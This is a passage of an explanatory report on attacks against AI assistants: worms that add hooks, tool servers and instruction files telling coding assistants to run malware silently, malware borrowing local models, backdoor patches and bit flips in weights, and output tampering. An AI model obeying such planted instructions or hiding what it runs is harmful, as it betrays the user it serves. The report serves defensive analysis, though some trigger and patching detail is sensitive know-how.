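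Socket judged the worm to be a pre-release build. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* reports that one package lacked its malicious payload, perhaps because the attacker published it too early. The same accounts also published four packages with no malicious features, which The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) calls "sleepers".

Independent analyses by Raj (*SANDWORM_MODE*, 2026) and CrowdStrike agree with Socket about the main design, including the locally installed tool server. Socket reports no count of infected computers and no test of how often the assistants obeyed the hidden instructions. npm removed the packages, and GitHub and Cloudflare, an internet services company, took down the infrastructure behind them. It is unknown how many assistants the worm altered before then.

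CrowdStrike investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours as possible grounds for an alert. Nine produced a usable signal, and only two were reliable enough for alerts that customers would see. The company says this is because coding assistants also write settings files, start other programs and contact online services all day. An alert for each of these actions would go off constantly on a developer's computer.

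### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

The original Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. It stole logins for npm and used them to publish infected versions of its victims' packages. On 11 May 2026, a wave called Mini Shai-Hulud began with packages from TanStack, a set of libraries for building web applications. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so later versions may come from other people.

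The May version of the worm added a start-up hook to Claude Code and an automatic task to VS Code. Both changes remain after the user uninstalls the infected package. VentureBeat reports that Socket found the same two changes in its own analysis.

Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes how Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant called Miasma look for AI coding tools in the user's home folder. They add a hook to Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI so that the malware runs at the start of every session. They leave the user's existing hooks in place, so the assistant keeps working normally. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* lists thirteen tools that Miasma tries to alter.

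Some assistants, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, read instruction files, and the worm adds text to these files telling the model to run the malware without mentioning it. This method is less dependable than a hook, which runs once the program accepts it, because the added text works only if the model complies. Tenable gives no figure for how often models do.

In June, Miasma also began to place such files in shared software projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a change to a project on 3 June that added one malicious program and five ways to start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would start it through hooks, VS Code through an automatic task, and Cursor through an instruction to the model. The project's test command would also start it. The attacker made the same change to four other projects by the same developer, all within 49 seconds,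 which suggests the changes were automated.

In these projects, the altered settings let the malware infect a clean computer. A developer could start it by downloading a project and opening it in her assistant, but she would usually have to approve a trust prompt first. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* says that most programs that act when a folder opens ask once whether to trust it, and that developers click through without reading. The prompt gives little protection against a worm already on the computer, since the worm can edit settings the user has already accepted.

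### Victims and damage

The analyses of the worms' code are detailed, and several companies reached similar conclusions independently. Much less is known about what happened to the assistants on victims' computers.

In May, The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reported that more than 2,500 GitHub repositories (online project folders) carried the worm's marker. The worm created them to hold stolen data. The security company StepSecurity treats their number as a minimum for the environments that lost credentials, but this may be wrong because one stolen login could be used to create several repositories. StepSecurity also traces the repositories to automated build systems, so the count is weak evidence of how many personal computers were infected, and it doesn't show how many assistants the worm altered.

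OpenAI was one of the victims, and its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data or altered its software. It replaced the certificates that identify its applications as genuine because the affected repositories contained them. The statement does not mention whether the malware changed the settings of any coding assistant on the two devices.

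404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own repositories. Microsoft restored them after a review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded their contents, according to a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. HaystackID's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* cautions that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories carried the files that target assistants.

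SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, including two that belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The search covered only part of GitHub, so the true number was probably higher. It seems safe to conclude that some Microsoft projects carried the hooks, but not that all of the disabled ones did. The count also doesn't show how many people opened an infected project.

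The documented damage is stolen credentials and the further spread they allowed. None of these accounts describes a victim who acted on a false answer from an altered assistant. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that Shai-Hulud now searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, though this is data theft rather than tampering. According to Trent (2026) in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, worms that steal logins and republish themselves had become routine by October.

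Anyone who installed an infected package should remove it and also check their assistants' settings. Socket recommends looking for tool servers that the user did not add. Tenable advises replacing GitHub tokens immediately, but Akamai found that the May version of the worm left a background program that erases the user's home folder if someone revokes the stolen token. It therefore seems safer to shut down the infected computer first, then revoke the token from another device. The owner can then recover their files without starting the infected system.

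### Are these files different from older start-up files?

Tenable argues that AI settings files are unusually attractive to attackers because developers trust them as ordinary configuration, programs execute them automatically, and models treat them as authoritative instructions. The company claims that no other class of file has all three properties.

Developers trust these files and seldom review them, as with many older files. A shell start-up file, for example, runs commands whenever the user opens a terminal window, and many developers haven't looked at theirs for years. SafeDep makes this complaint about a range of files that editors and package managers use. Miasma placed the same short launch command in seven kinds of file, several of which have nothing to do with AI.

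Malware has also long run automatically through services that macOS, Linux and Windows start at login, whether or not the user opens an assistant that day. *TanStack was not the whole story* reports that Mini Shai-Hulud used start-up services on macOS and Linux as well as changing Claude Code and VS Code. SANDWORM_MODE set up commands that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, would run in the user's existing and future projects. The attackers behind these worms would have had less reason to include the older methods if AI settings were a clearly better way to stay on a computer.

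The third property is new, because no model reads a shell start-up file as guidance on how to behave. But Tenable treats several kinds of AI file as one class, and most of them lack at least one of the properties, so the table lists each kind separately.

| File or setting | Starts a program automatically? | Gives the model text to follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up file | Yes, with each new terminal window | No |
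| Login service | Yes, when the user logs in | No |
| Git hook | Yes, at certain steps in a developer's work | No |
| VS Code folder task | Yes, when a trusted folder opens | No |
| Assistant's start-up hook | Yes, with each session | Sometimes, through the command's output |
| Assistant's instruction file | No, unless the model decides to run something | Yes |
| Tool server entry | Usually, when the assistant starts | Yes, through the tool descriptions |

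An instruction file cannot run anything by itself, and the model may refuse to follow it, as Claude Code did with the AGENTS.md file found in a customer's Downloads folder. A start-up hook runs regardless of what the model does, but it gives the model instructions only if the hook outputs suitable text. The tool server entry fits Tenable's description best, because the assistant starts the attacker's program and then passes that program's text to the model. SANDWORM_MODE used this method, although Tenable's argument is about hooks and instruction files.

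Tenable is right that these files offer attackers something new, but its description fits some of the files much better than others. The company also says that influence over the agent is more powerful than shell access (the ability to run commands on the computer), but the reverse seems true for a worm that is already installed. The worm used shell access to change the settings, and it still has that access afterwards. The change also gives it influence over a program that the user consults and that may be logged in to her other accounts.

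### Malware that borrows a local model

Malware can also use an AI model on the victim's computer. The malware sends the model a request, as any other program could, and uses the reply. This does not change the model's weights, settings or later answers to its owner, so it is not tampering with the AI. At most, the owner might notice that the computer is slower for a while.

*Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration of this built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The program looked for models and related software that it could reach without elevated privileges. It carried descriptions of the functions it needed but not the harmful code. It prompted a local copy of Google's Gemma 3 to write each function, checked that the reply was valid code, and ran it.

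The model's safety training was a fairly weak obstacle. In a preliminary test, Gemma 3 refused an openly malicious request but complied when the researchers presented it as defensive security work. They also found that it readily wrote small pieces of code that looked harmless separately. They conclude that a model with strong safety training gives some protection, while an "uncensored" model, altered to remove its refusals, gives none. This particular method does not work on a computer with no local model.

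This was a proof of concept with one family of models, and the researchers report no success rate across different computers. An attacker cannot know in advance which model a victim has, if any, a problem that ordinary malware avoids by carrying its own code. SANDWORM_MODE's unfinished rewriting feature shows that at least one real attacker considered the idea. The feature was set up to use a DeepSeek coding model through Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. The Nx malware went further and tried to use its victims' AI command-line tools, although the models behind those tools normally run on servers.

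The same malware can both borrow a model and tamper with an AI program. SANDWORM_MODE contained working code to alter assistants and an unfinished plan to borrow a model. Malware can also use a borrowed model to help it tamper. Oesch and colleagues had Gemma 3 write code that searched for a set of training data and secretly deleted files from it. This didn't change Gemma 3, but a model later trained on the remaining data could be worse.

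## Changing the model itself

If an assistant's model runs on the user's computer, its weights are stored there, and malware can change them. The assistant could then read the genuine invoice, have accurate notes in its memory and the right tools in its settings, and still write 9026 in the payment form. *Model tampering* means changing the weights, or the accompanying files that a program uses to interpret the model's output, on the computer where the model runs.

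Malware can edit a few weights in the model file on disk or replace the whole file. The program then loads the wrong weights every time it starts. Malware can also wait until the program has loaded an intact file and then overwrite some of the weights in memory. This leaves the file on disk correct, but the change disappears when the program closes the model, so the malware has to repeat it. An attacker can also cause errors in the memory hardware that change single bits without any program writing to them.

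Hiding ordinary malware in a model file is different from altering the model's weights. Some file formats can hold program code along with the weights, and the code runs as soon as a program loads the file. An attacker can use such a file to deliver an infostealer, and the model may answer normally while the infostealer collects passwords. The file is then a means of infection, like a fake ChatGPT installer. Formats that hold only data prevent this, but they don't protect against altered weights, which are also data.

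### Editing the file

In *Guarding AI Models From Malicious Alterations in the AI PC Era*, from the security company Trend Micro, Flores, Lin and Reyes changed a single bias in SqueezeNet, a small image classifier from Microsoft's sample programs for Windows. A bias is a learned number that the model adds to a result regardless of the picture. The altered classifier answered "goldfish" every time, even for a red panda. One number can do this if it raises the score for "goldfish" so much that no picture can give another answer a higher score.

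They also tampered with the classifier's answers by editing a text file of labels. The classifier produces only numbers, and the program looks up the matching animal names in this file. After the edit, the program displayed whatever text they had put there, although the model was still correct. Language models use a similar table to turn tokens back into text. Changing that table would affect every answer containing the altered token, so it would be a clumsy way to redirect one payment.

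This was an illustration with one small model, in an article that also promotes a Trend Micro product for protecting model files. Anyone who tried the goldfish classifier on two photographs would see that it was broken, but Flores and colleagues point out that some models work where nobody checks each answer. For example, a security camera may record only when its model detects something, and it would not record a burglar misclassified as a goldfish.

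Changing what a language model says about one subject takes more than altering one bias. The most straightforward method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training with extra examples. The attacker can do this on his own computer with a public copy of the model, so the malware only has to put the result in place. For a comparison in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi. With 300 training examples, the answers shifted in the intended direction on 89.6% of test prompts. Their fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, about 2.3 million here, that adjust the weights' effect. At two bytes each, these numbers would fill less than five megabytes.

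The privileges malware needs to change a model file depend on where the file is stored. People who download models themselves usually keep them in their own accounts, where malware with ordinary user privileges can change them. Apps from the Windows store are kept in a protected folder, where changing files requires special permissions. If several programs share one model file, changing it affects all of them. An edited file no longer matches the publisher's hash, but this reveals the edit only if something on the computer or outside it checks the hash.

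### Patching a model while it runs

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) described how an attacker could damage a model by changing single bits of its weights in memory. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed that ordinary software could write new weights into a running model so that it misbehaves only on certain inputs. Earlier researchers had built hidden behaviour into models before the victim received them. Costales and colleagues instead assumed the same attacker as in the invoice case, one who can already run code on the victim's computer, with administrator privileges on Windows or root on Linux if necessary.

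The attacker could set the weights to zero or to random values, but the user would soon notice. The researchers were more interested in a *trigger*, an input feature that makes a tampered model misbehave. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In the invoice case, the trigger might be the supplier's name. The assistant would handle invoices from other suppliers correctly, so the user would have no reason to distrust it.

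The attacker needs an exact copy of the model to prepare the change. In 2020, getting one could mean extracting the weights from a commercial product, but anyone can now download the weights of many models that people run at home.

The attacker collects some ordinary inputs, adds the trigger to copies of some of them, and labels these copies with the answer he wants. He calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the model's errors on this mixed set. He then retrains only a small number of the weights with large gradients. The mixed set also contains ordinary inputs with correct labels, so the retraining preserves the model's normal behaviour. The result is a short list of new values, called a patch, which the malware writes over the old ones in the running program's memory.

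A small patch is easier to deliver than a whole model. The largest of the four models in the study took up 184 megabytes, and the researchers wanted to send and overwrite as little of it as possible. They tried changing scattered weights and also weights next to each other in memory, which the malware can replace in a single step.

They called a patch *effective* if it lowered accuracy on normal inputs by no more than five percentage points and produced the attacker's answer on more than 90% of inputs with the trigger. For a *highly effective* patch, the drop in accuracy had to be less than one point and the success rate more than 95%. The table shows what happened when they changed a block of up to 100 neighbouring weights in every layer (stage of calculation) of each model.

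| Model | Number of weights | Answer the attacker wants | Accuracy on normal inputs, before and after | Attacker's answer on triggered inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious PDF files | 107,400 | "Harmless" | 96.5%, 95.7% | 54.1%, 97.3% |
| Reader of handwritten digits | 3.3 million | "5" | 99.2%, 98.2% | 8.9%, 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 45.9 million | "Dog" | 95.0%, 92.9% | 9.9%, 97.0% |
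| Steering for a self-driving car | 2.1 million | A right turn | 98.1%, 99.98% | 33.2%, 99.9% |

The researchers rate the patch for the CIFAR-10 model as effective and the other three as highly effective. The triggers were simple. The digit reader's trigger was four altered pixels in the corner of a picture, and the PDF detector's was a certain length of author name combined with a certain number of images.

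CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 model was the hardest test because it was by far the largest. The researchers then tried to use fewer weights. They chose a block of 250 neighbouring weights in each of four of the model's 32 layers and changed only those, about 1,000 of 45.9 million weights, or 0.002%. The patched model classified 91.0% of normal pictures correctly, down from 95.0%, and classified 90.8% of triggered pictures as dogs, which only just met the standard for an effective patch. Changing scattered weights instead gave somewhat better results, 92.2% and 92.8%. When the researchers chose the blocks at random and retrained them in the same way, the results fell to 89.0% and 82.5%, so the choice of weights matters.

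The attack on the PDF detector required even fewer changes. Modifying a single block of ten weights in the first layer produced the attacker's answer on 93.0% of triggered files. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because half the test files really were harmless and the unmodified detector already gave the attacker's answer on 54.1%. The steering results also look better than they are, because the researchers counted a steering angle as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the target, which is a very generous margin for driving a car.

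The attacker doesn't need much training data. With only 1% of it, and larger patches of up to 1,000 weights in every layer, the attack still met the standard for effectiveness on three of the four models. It narrowly missed on the PDF detector, at 89.4%. Costales and colleagues also made a patch for the digit reader that defeated STRIP, a detector that looks for triggered inputs while a model is running.

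They argue that altered weights are harder to investigate than ordinary malicious code. An expert can usually work out what a piece of malware was meant to do by reading its instructions. Nobody can reliably work out the purpose of a change from a thousand altered numbers, so the owner may never find out which inputs triggered the wrong answers. This difficulty matters for assessing the damage, but less for repairing it. If the file on the disk is sound, restarting the program on a clean system restores the right weights, whatever the patch was for.

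Malware can also tamper with a model in the graphics card's memory. One published attack worked on TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe, three frameworks for building and running models, and made their predictions no better than random guessing. This is cruder than a trigger, because users will soon stop relying on a model that guesses at random.

### Making the hardware fail

A program can also change memory it isn't permitted to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, it reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in nearby rows, and a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. The affected row may belong to another user or to the operating system.

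Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and cloud servers. They tested four sections of its memory, spending about 30 hours on each, and found only eight bits they could flip. Some of these were in very damaging positions.

The tested models stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the remaining digits. The exponent sets the size of the number in powers of two. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 raises it by 16, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

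The researchers tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two flips changed the highest exponent bit and, in the worst of 50 attempts for each model, cut accuracy from 57–80% to 0.12% or less, about what random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would give. The other two flips changed less important digits and had almost no effect.

The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim shared a graphics card, as cloud customers sometimes do, and the card's error correction was off. None of the bit flips was in a position that would damage a model with 32-bit weights. A laptop RTX 3080 and an A100, a server card, showed no flips.

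In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to gain privileges. Starting with an ordinary user's program on an A6000, they corrupted the card's page tables, which record the parts of memory a program may use. This gave the program access to all of the card's memory. The researchers then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the kernel, to get full root access to the computer. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach, was on.

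They also used their access to the card's memory to tamper with AI programs without changing any weights. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library carries out much of the arithmetic for models on its cards. The researchers changed one instruction in the card's copy of the library, which reduced the accuracy of the same five image classifiers to about 0.1% and changed the running time by less than 7%. This is tampering with the program's code, but it has the same effect on the answers as changing the weights, and comparing the weights with the originals would not reveal it.

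These attacks again needed error correction to be off, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on as a defence, but this no longer stops every such attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported far stronger hammering on four NVIDIA workstation cards, with up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte when error correction was off. The usual error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small group and detects two, but it can't reliably handle three. The researchers gained root access on an A6000 with error correction on. They took about four days to find usable bits and less than two minutes to carry out the attack.

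The newer attack still doesn't work on every card. It produced no bit flips on an RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 or any of the cards the researchers tried from NVIDIA's later Ada generation. They say these cards may be immune or may only need a more sophisticated access pattern, so the results give home users with gaming cards some reassurance but no guarantee.

Malware with kernel control is a more serious threat to a local model than the attacks in these studies. The attackers in the studies start without administrator privileges, and they need Rowhammer because the operating system won't let them write to the victim's memory. Malware with kernel control can directly overwrite any number of chosen weights, even on cards where nobody has ever produced a bit flip. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because it repairs accidental changes but accepts a deliberate write as correct data. For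 malware on a personal computer, Rowhammer is mainly useful as a way to obtain root access.

### Twelve bits in a language model

Yan and colleagues' July 2026 study is mostly about bit flips that change a language model's opinions. They tested three public models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, whose names give the approximate number of weights in billions. They aimed to make each model praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi and, separately, to make it doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

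Like Costales and colleagues, they used gradients to find the most influential parts of the model, but they looked for individual bits. They scored the attitude in each answer with a separate classifier, which let them calculate how a change in any weight would shift that attitude. They then searched the most promising bits for a small combination that produced the desired opinion without changing answers on other subjects.

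Flipping 12 bits in Llama was enough to make its answers favor Coca-Cola. Before the change, the model answered that whether Coca-Cola was a good soda depended on personal taste and health concerns. Afterwards, it described the drink as fantastic. When the researchers asked which company was more environmentally friendly, the altered model praised Coca-Cola's packaging and falsely stated that Pepsi had no environmental strategies. The original model had credited both companies with some.

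| Model | Shift towards Coca-Cola and against Pepsi | Shift on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.8% | 59.0% |

These percentages are the share of test prompts on which the attitude moved more than 0.2 in the intended direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a success may be only a mild change in tone. The unaltered models also met this threshold on 9% to 15% of prompts, because their answers vary from one run to the next. Each case had 78 test prompts, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little.

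The side effects in Llama were very small. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, and its attitude to 14 other brands moved by 0.021 on average. A user who tried the model on ordinary questions would probably notice nothing wrong. Yan and colleagues call their attack trigger-free because the attacker doesn't have to insert a special word or pattern. By the definition used here, the subject is the trigger, because the model misbehaves only when someone asks about Coca-Cola.

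The researchers assumed that an attacker could flip the 12 bits and did not use Rowhammer to flip them. This leaves serious doubt about whether a remote attacker or another customer on the same cloud server could carry out the attack, since they would need weak memory cells in exactly the right places. The assumption hardly matters for malware with administrator privileges, which can write the 12 bits itself.

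Such malware can also change more than 12 bits. The small number is impressive because Rowhammer attackers can flip only a few bits, and flipping 12 random bits succeeded on just 19.3% of prompts. In the same comparison, flipping the 12 chosen bits succeeded on 85.0% of prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 89.6%. An attacker who can replace the model file might as well use fine-tuning, for which good tools and instructions already exist.

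### From small classifiers to large language models

Costales and colleagues tested models with at most 46 million weights. People now run language models with several billion weights on their own computers, usually in compressed form. A patch that covered the same 0.002% of an eight-billion-weight model would contain about 160,000 weights, or some 80 kilobytes at four bits each, which malware could easily deliver. However, that proportion came from one image classifier and is not a general rule. The 12 bits in Llama suggest that a language model may need far fewer changes for some purposes.

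Compression makes small adjustments harder. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and a slight change from retraining may round back to the existing value. The attacker has to choose among the permitted values, or retrain the uncompressed model and compress it again. Publishers also offer the same model in several compressed versions, and a patch prepared for one won't fit another, though malware on the computer can detect which version the user has.

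Compressing weights to four-bit whole numbers also removes the exponents that made *GPUHammer* so destructive. But many compressed formats store weights in small groups that share a scaling factor, often a 16-bit number with its own exponent. One wrong bit in that factor could distort the whole group.

Several studies suggest that compressed language models are fragile. *SBFA* (2025) cites earlier work in which three to ten bit flips caused large losses of accuracy in models with eight-bit weights, and reports that a single well-chosen flip can break a language model in either floating-point or compressed form. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) studies models in .gguf files, a common format for running language models at home. Its attack program runs on the victim's computer and locates a bit that the attacker already knows to be vulnerable, which is close to what malware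 would do.

Breaking a model is much easier than steering it, though. Yan and colleagues tried the method from *SBFA* on their Coca-Cola test with Llama, and it succeeded on 10.3% of prompts, no better than the untouched model's 12.8%. A broken assistant doesn't help an attacker who wants a payment sent to 9026, because the user will close it and fill in the form herself.

Even the slanted models required less precision than the invoice attack would. A classifier gives one answer from a short list, and a change in attitude can take many forms and still count as a success. The invoice attack requires the model to enter one exact account number in the right field, after several rounds of tool calls, and only for this supplier. Success rates in the study also fell from the smallest model to the largest. The three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason, but the results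 don't support the idea that bigger models are easier to steer this way.

Yan and colleagues list two other recent bit-flip methods, TFL and Flip-Agent, that aim to make language models and agents produce chosen outputs. They also list several projects that trained triggers into language models. Together with their own fine-tuning result, this work makes it likely that a competent attacker could build an invoice trigger into a local model if the malware can replace the whole file. A patch of a few hundred weights is much less certain to work, because none of these experiments tested a payment to a particular account on a home computer. Researchers staged all of the experiments, and none is evidence that criminals have altered a local model's weights.

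### When a false note works better

For the invoice, an attacker would usually do better to plant a false note in the assistant's memory than to change the model. He can write "this supplier has changed banks" in a minute, without a copy of the model, training examples or a graphics card. Planting the note often requires only the user's privileges, and it also works when the model is on a server. The evidence for false notes is also closer to the attacker's purpose, because Wang and colleagues tested false memories on an agent with a working payment account, whereas Yan and colleagues tested a preference for Coca-Cola.

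A user who installs a newer model unknowingly removes any tampering with the old model's weights, and the attacker has to prepare another patch for the new one. A false note in the assistant's memory remains and may work just as well with the new model.

Altering the weights has advantages for other purposes. Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to recommend one company's products whenever the subject comes up, over many months. He could put an instruction in the assistant's memory, but the user might read it, the program might not retrieve it at the right moment, and the model might refuse to follow it. Changing the weights avoids all three problems, and the change would remain even if the user cleared the assistant's memory and restored its settings.

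Changing the weights may also work better than a false note when the note would contradict the invoice and lead the assistant to ask which number is right. The attacker could train the model on such invoices to write 9026 without asking, although he would have to test this carefully.

Some models have no written instructions or memory to alter. The PDF detector in the study by Costales and colleagues, for example, takes a list of measurements from a file and classifies the file as malicious or safe. An attacker who patched the detector could get his own malicious files past it for as long as the patch lasted, while it still caught other attackers' files. With administrator privileges, he could often switch the detector off instead, but the user might notice that it was no longer running.

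Retraining a model to write one wrong account number is a lot of work for malware that already controls the computer. The malware can instead let the unmodified model fill in the correct number and change it afterwards.

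## Changing what the user sees and what the computer does

*Output tampering* changes a correct answer or tool call after the model produces it but before it reaches the screen, a file or a tool. In the invoice case, the assistant reads the genuine invoice and writes 4471, and the malware replaces this with 9026. The context, settings and weights are all unaltered, and the model may even run on a server.

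The malware can change the displayed text, the agent's action or the record of what happened. If it changes only the displayed text, the agent's work continues as before, and the attacker gains something only if the user acts on the false text. If it changes the action, the attack works whether or not the user reads anything. For example, the agent may request a payment to account 4471 while the computer submits one to account 9026. If it changes the record, it alters the chat histories, transcripts or account statements that the user would need later to find out what went wrong.

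A false record can also affect later answers. If malware changes 4471 to 9026 in the stored copy of an earlier reply, an agent such as Codex sends the false number back to the model with the next request, so tampering with the model's output also tampers with its later input.

### How malware altered online banking

About twenty years ago, criminals were changing both the transfers people made on bank websites and the receipts they saw. *Concepts against Man-in-the-Browser Attacks* (Gühring, 2006) describes the method. The malware installs an extension (a small add-on program) in the victim's browser, and the extension checks each page she opens against a list of banks. When she logs in to her real bank and submits a transfer, the extension saves the details she typed, replaces them with the attacker's and lets the browser send the form. The bank makes the transfer and returns a receipt.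 The extension then puts the saved details back into the receipt, so she sees the transfer she meant to make.

Encrypting the connection to the bank didn't stop the malware, because encryption protects data only on its way between the browser and the bank. The malware changed forms before the browser encrypted them and pages after the browser decrypted them. Siebert's talk for the security company G Data, *Advanced Techniques in Modern Banking Trojans*, describes a version that works without an extension. Browsers leave encryption to a few network functions, and the malware redirects calls to those functions through its own code.

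Stronger login methods didn't help either. Gühring lists one-time codes, smart cards and biometrics among the methods the attack defeats. They correctly establish that the right person has logged in, but they don't check which payment she wanted to make.

URLZone, a banking trojan that appeared in 2009, shows how well this worked. Mills reports in *New Banking Trojan Steals Data* that about 90,000 computers visited the websites that spread it and 6,400 became infected. The criminals stole nearly $438,000 from a few hundred of the victims in 22 days. The security company Finjan got these statistics from the criminals' control server, which they had left unsecured.

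The URLZone trojan made transfers through the victim's browser while she was logged in to her bank. It removed them from the list of transactions on her screen and showed the balance she would have had without the theft. In an example from Dark Reading's *New Trojan Evades Banks' Anti-Fraud Systems*, the criminals took 8,576 euros, but the screen showed a transfer of 53.94 euros. Victims found out when they used an uninfected computer or a cash machine, or when the bank refused a payment for lack of funds.

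A later version had a configuration file that listed the targeted banks and contained templates for altering their pages. Tan found that the malware also used this file to create false transaction logs (*URLZone reloaded*, 2012). Templates work well on bank pages because the account number and balance always appear in the same places. An AI program can word the same answer in many ways. Replacing an account number in that answer is still easy, but slanting a page of advice requires software that can write, so some attacks on AI programs use a second language model.

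### Tests on AI programs

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice if the code they copied from ChatGPT differed from the code on the screen. They built a browser extension that sent each request to ChatGPT and also sent it, with added instructions to write insecure code, to a small Llama model on their own server. The page showed ChatGPT's answer unaltered, but when the user pressed the copy button, the extension put the Llama model's code on the clipboard.

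Thirteen people with programming and security experience used ChatGPT with this extension to write two programs, one to store website comments in a database and one for encryption. Ten submitted code with the planted flaw in both tasks. One participant noticed that the pasted code was unfamiliar and submitted clean code, but thought the clipboard still held something from the previous participant.

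Ryu and colleagues counted flaws in the submitted code, so the attack's success rate doesn't quite measure how many people failed to notice it. The extension replaced ChatGPT's code only when both models had produced exactly one piece of code in the same language. Some of the other three participants may have submitted clean code because the extension hadn't replaced ChatGPT's code.

The study also tested a second attack on eight other people by altering the instructions in their ChatGPT accounts. Across all 21 participants, programming expertise made little difference to the number of flaws they missed. Participants who had more often considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious missed fewer flaws (correlation −0.44). This is weak evidence because the group was small and the researchers tested several such correlations.

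ChatGPT has improved since the experiments with participants ended in May 2025, but a better model would not have stopped the extension, because the code ChatGPT wrote never reached the clipboard. Coding agents that write directly to files don't use the clipboard, but malware can alter the files afterwards. Ryu and colleagues exclude that attack because it was possible long before AI wrote code.

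SquareX, a browser security company, built a test extension that replaced the AI sidebar, the panel beside a web page where the user talks to an assistant, with a copy. According to SecurityWeek, the extension got answers from a language model and added malicious steps when the user asked for certain kinds of instructions. SC Media reports that the extension needed permission to access websites and store data. SquareX demonstrated the attack on Comet, an AI browser, and *AI Sidebar Spoofing* says that it was also possible on Brave, Edge and Firefox. Strictly speaking, this is impersonation, because the real assistant never receives the question, but the user still reads an altered answer under the real assistant's name.

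LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes another test, in which an extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked it a question and sent the answer to an outside log. The extension then deleted the conversation, so the user's chat history showed no sign of it. LayerX, which sells browser security, says the extension needed no special permissions. However, the *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, says that an extension that runs scripts on a site normally triggers a notice that it can read and change the user's data on that site.

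None of these tests changed an agent's tool call on its way from the model to the tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) considers a related attack, in which a hostile script on a web page changes the set of tools an agent can see there. One aim is to redirect the agent's work while the task still appears to finish normally. The attack influences which tool the model chooses, whereas malware on the computer could wait until the model has chosen the right tool and then change the account number in the call.

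### What real extensions have done

The malicious extensions found outside the laboratory have mostly stolen conversations. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that read ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and sent them to the attacker every 30 minutes. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports on a supposed ad blocker for ChatGPT that copied whole pages to a private Discord channel. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analyses an extension called Perplexity Search, which sent users' questions through the attacker's server and then to the real Perplexity, so users still got the answers they expected.

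None of these analyses, and apparently no other public report, describes criminals altering AI answers this way. The extensions that copied conversations probably could have done so, because a Chrome extension with permission to read a site's pages can also change them. Stolen conversations may be easier to profit from, since an altered answer earns nothing until someone acts on it.

### Confirming the payment on a phone

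Gühring's main remedy for altered transfers was to have the bank send the details of each transfer to the customer's phone, with a code to approve it. The customer checks the amount and account number the bank received and types the code into the bank's website only if they are right. The message has to arrive on a separate device, and Gühring warns that email and internet calls often go through the computer used for banking, where malware can alter them too.

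Suppose the malware changes only the display. The user asks the assistant for the supplier's account number so she can pay with the banking app on her phone. The assistant answers 4471, but the screen shows 9026, the attacker's account, and she types that into the app. The bank asks her to confirm a payment to 9026, and she does because it is the number she expects. The attacker gets the money even though every message from the bank was accurate. If the assistant had filled in the payment form itself, the money would have gone to 4471 despite the false display.

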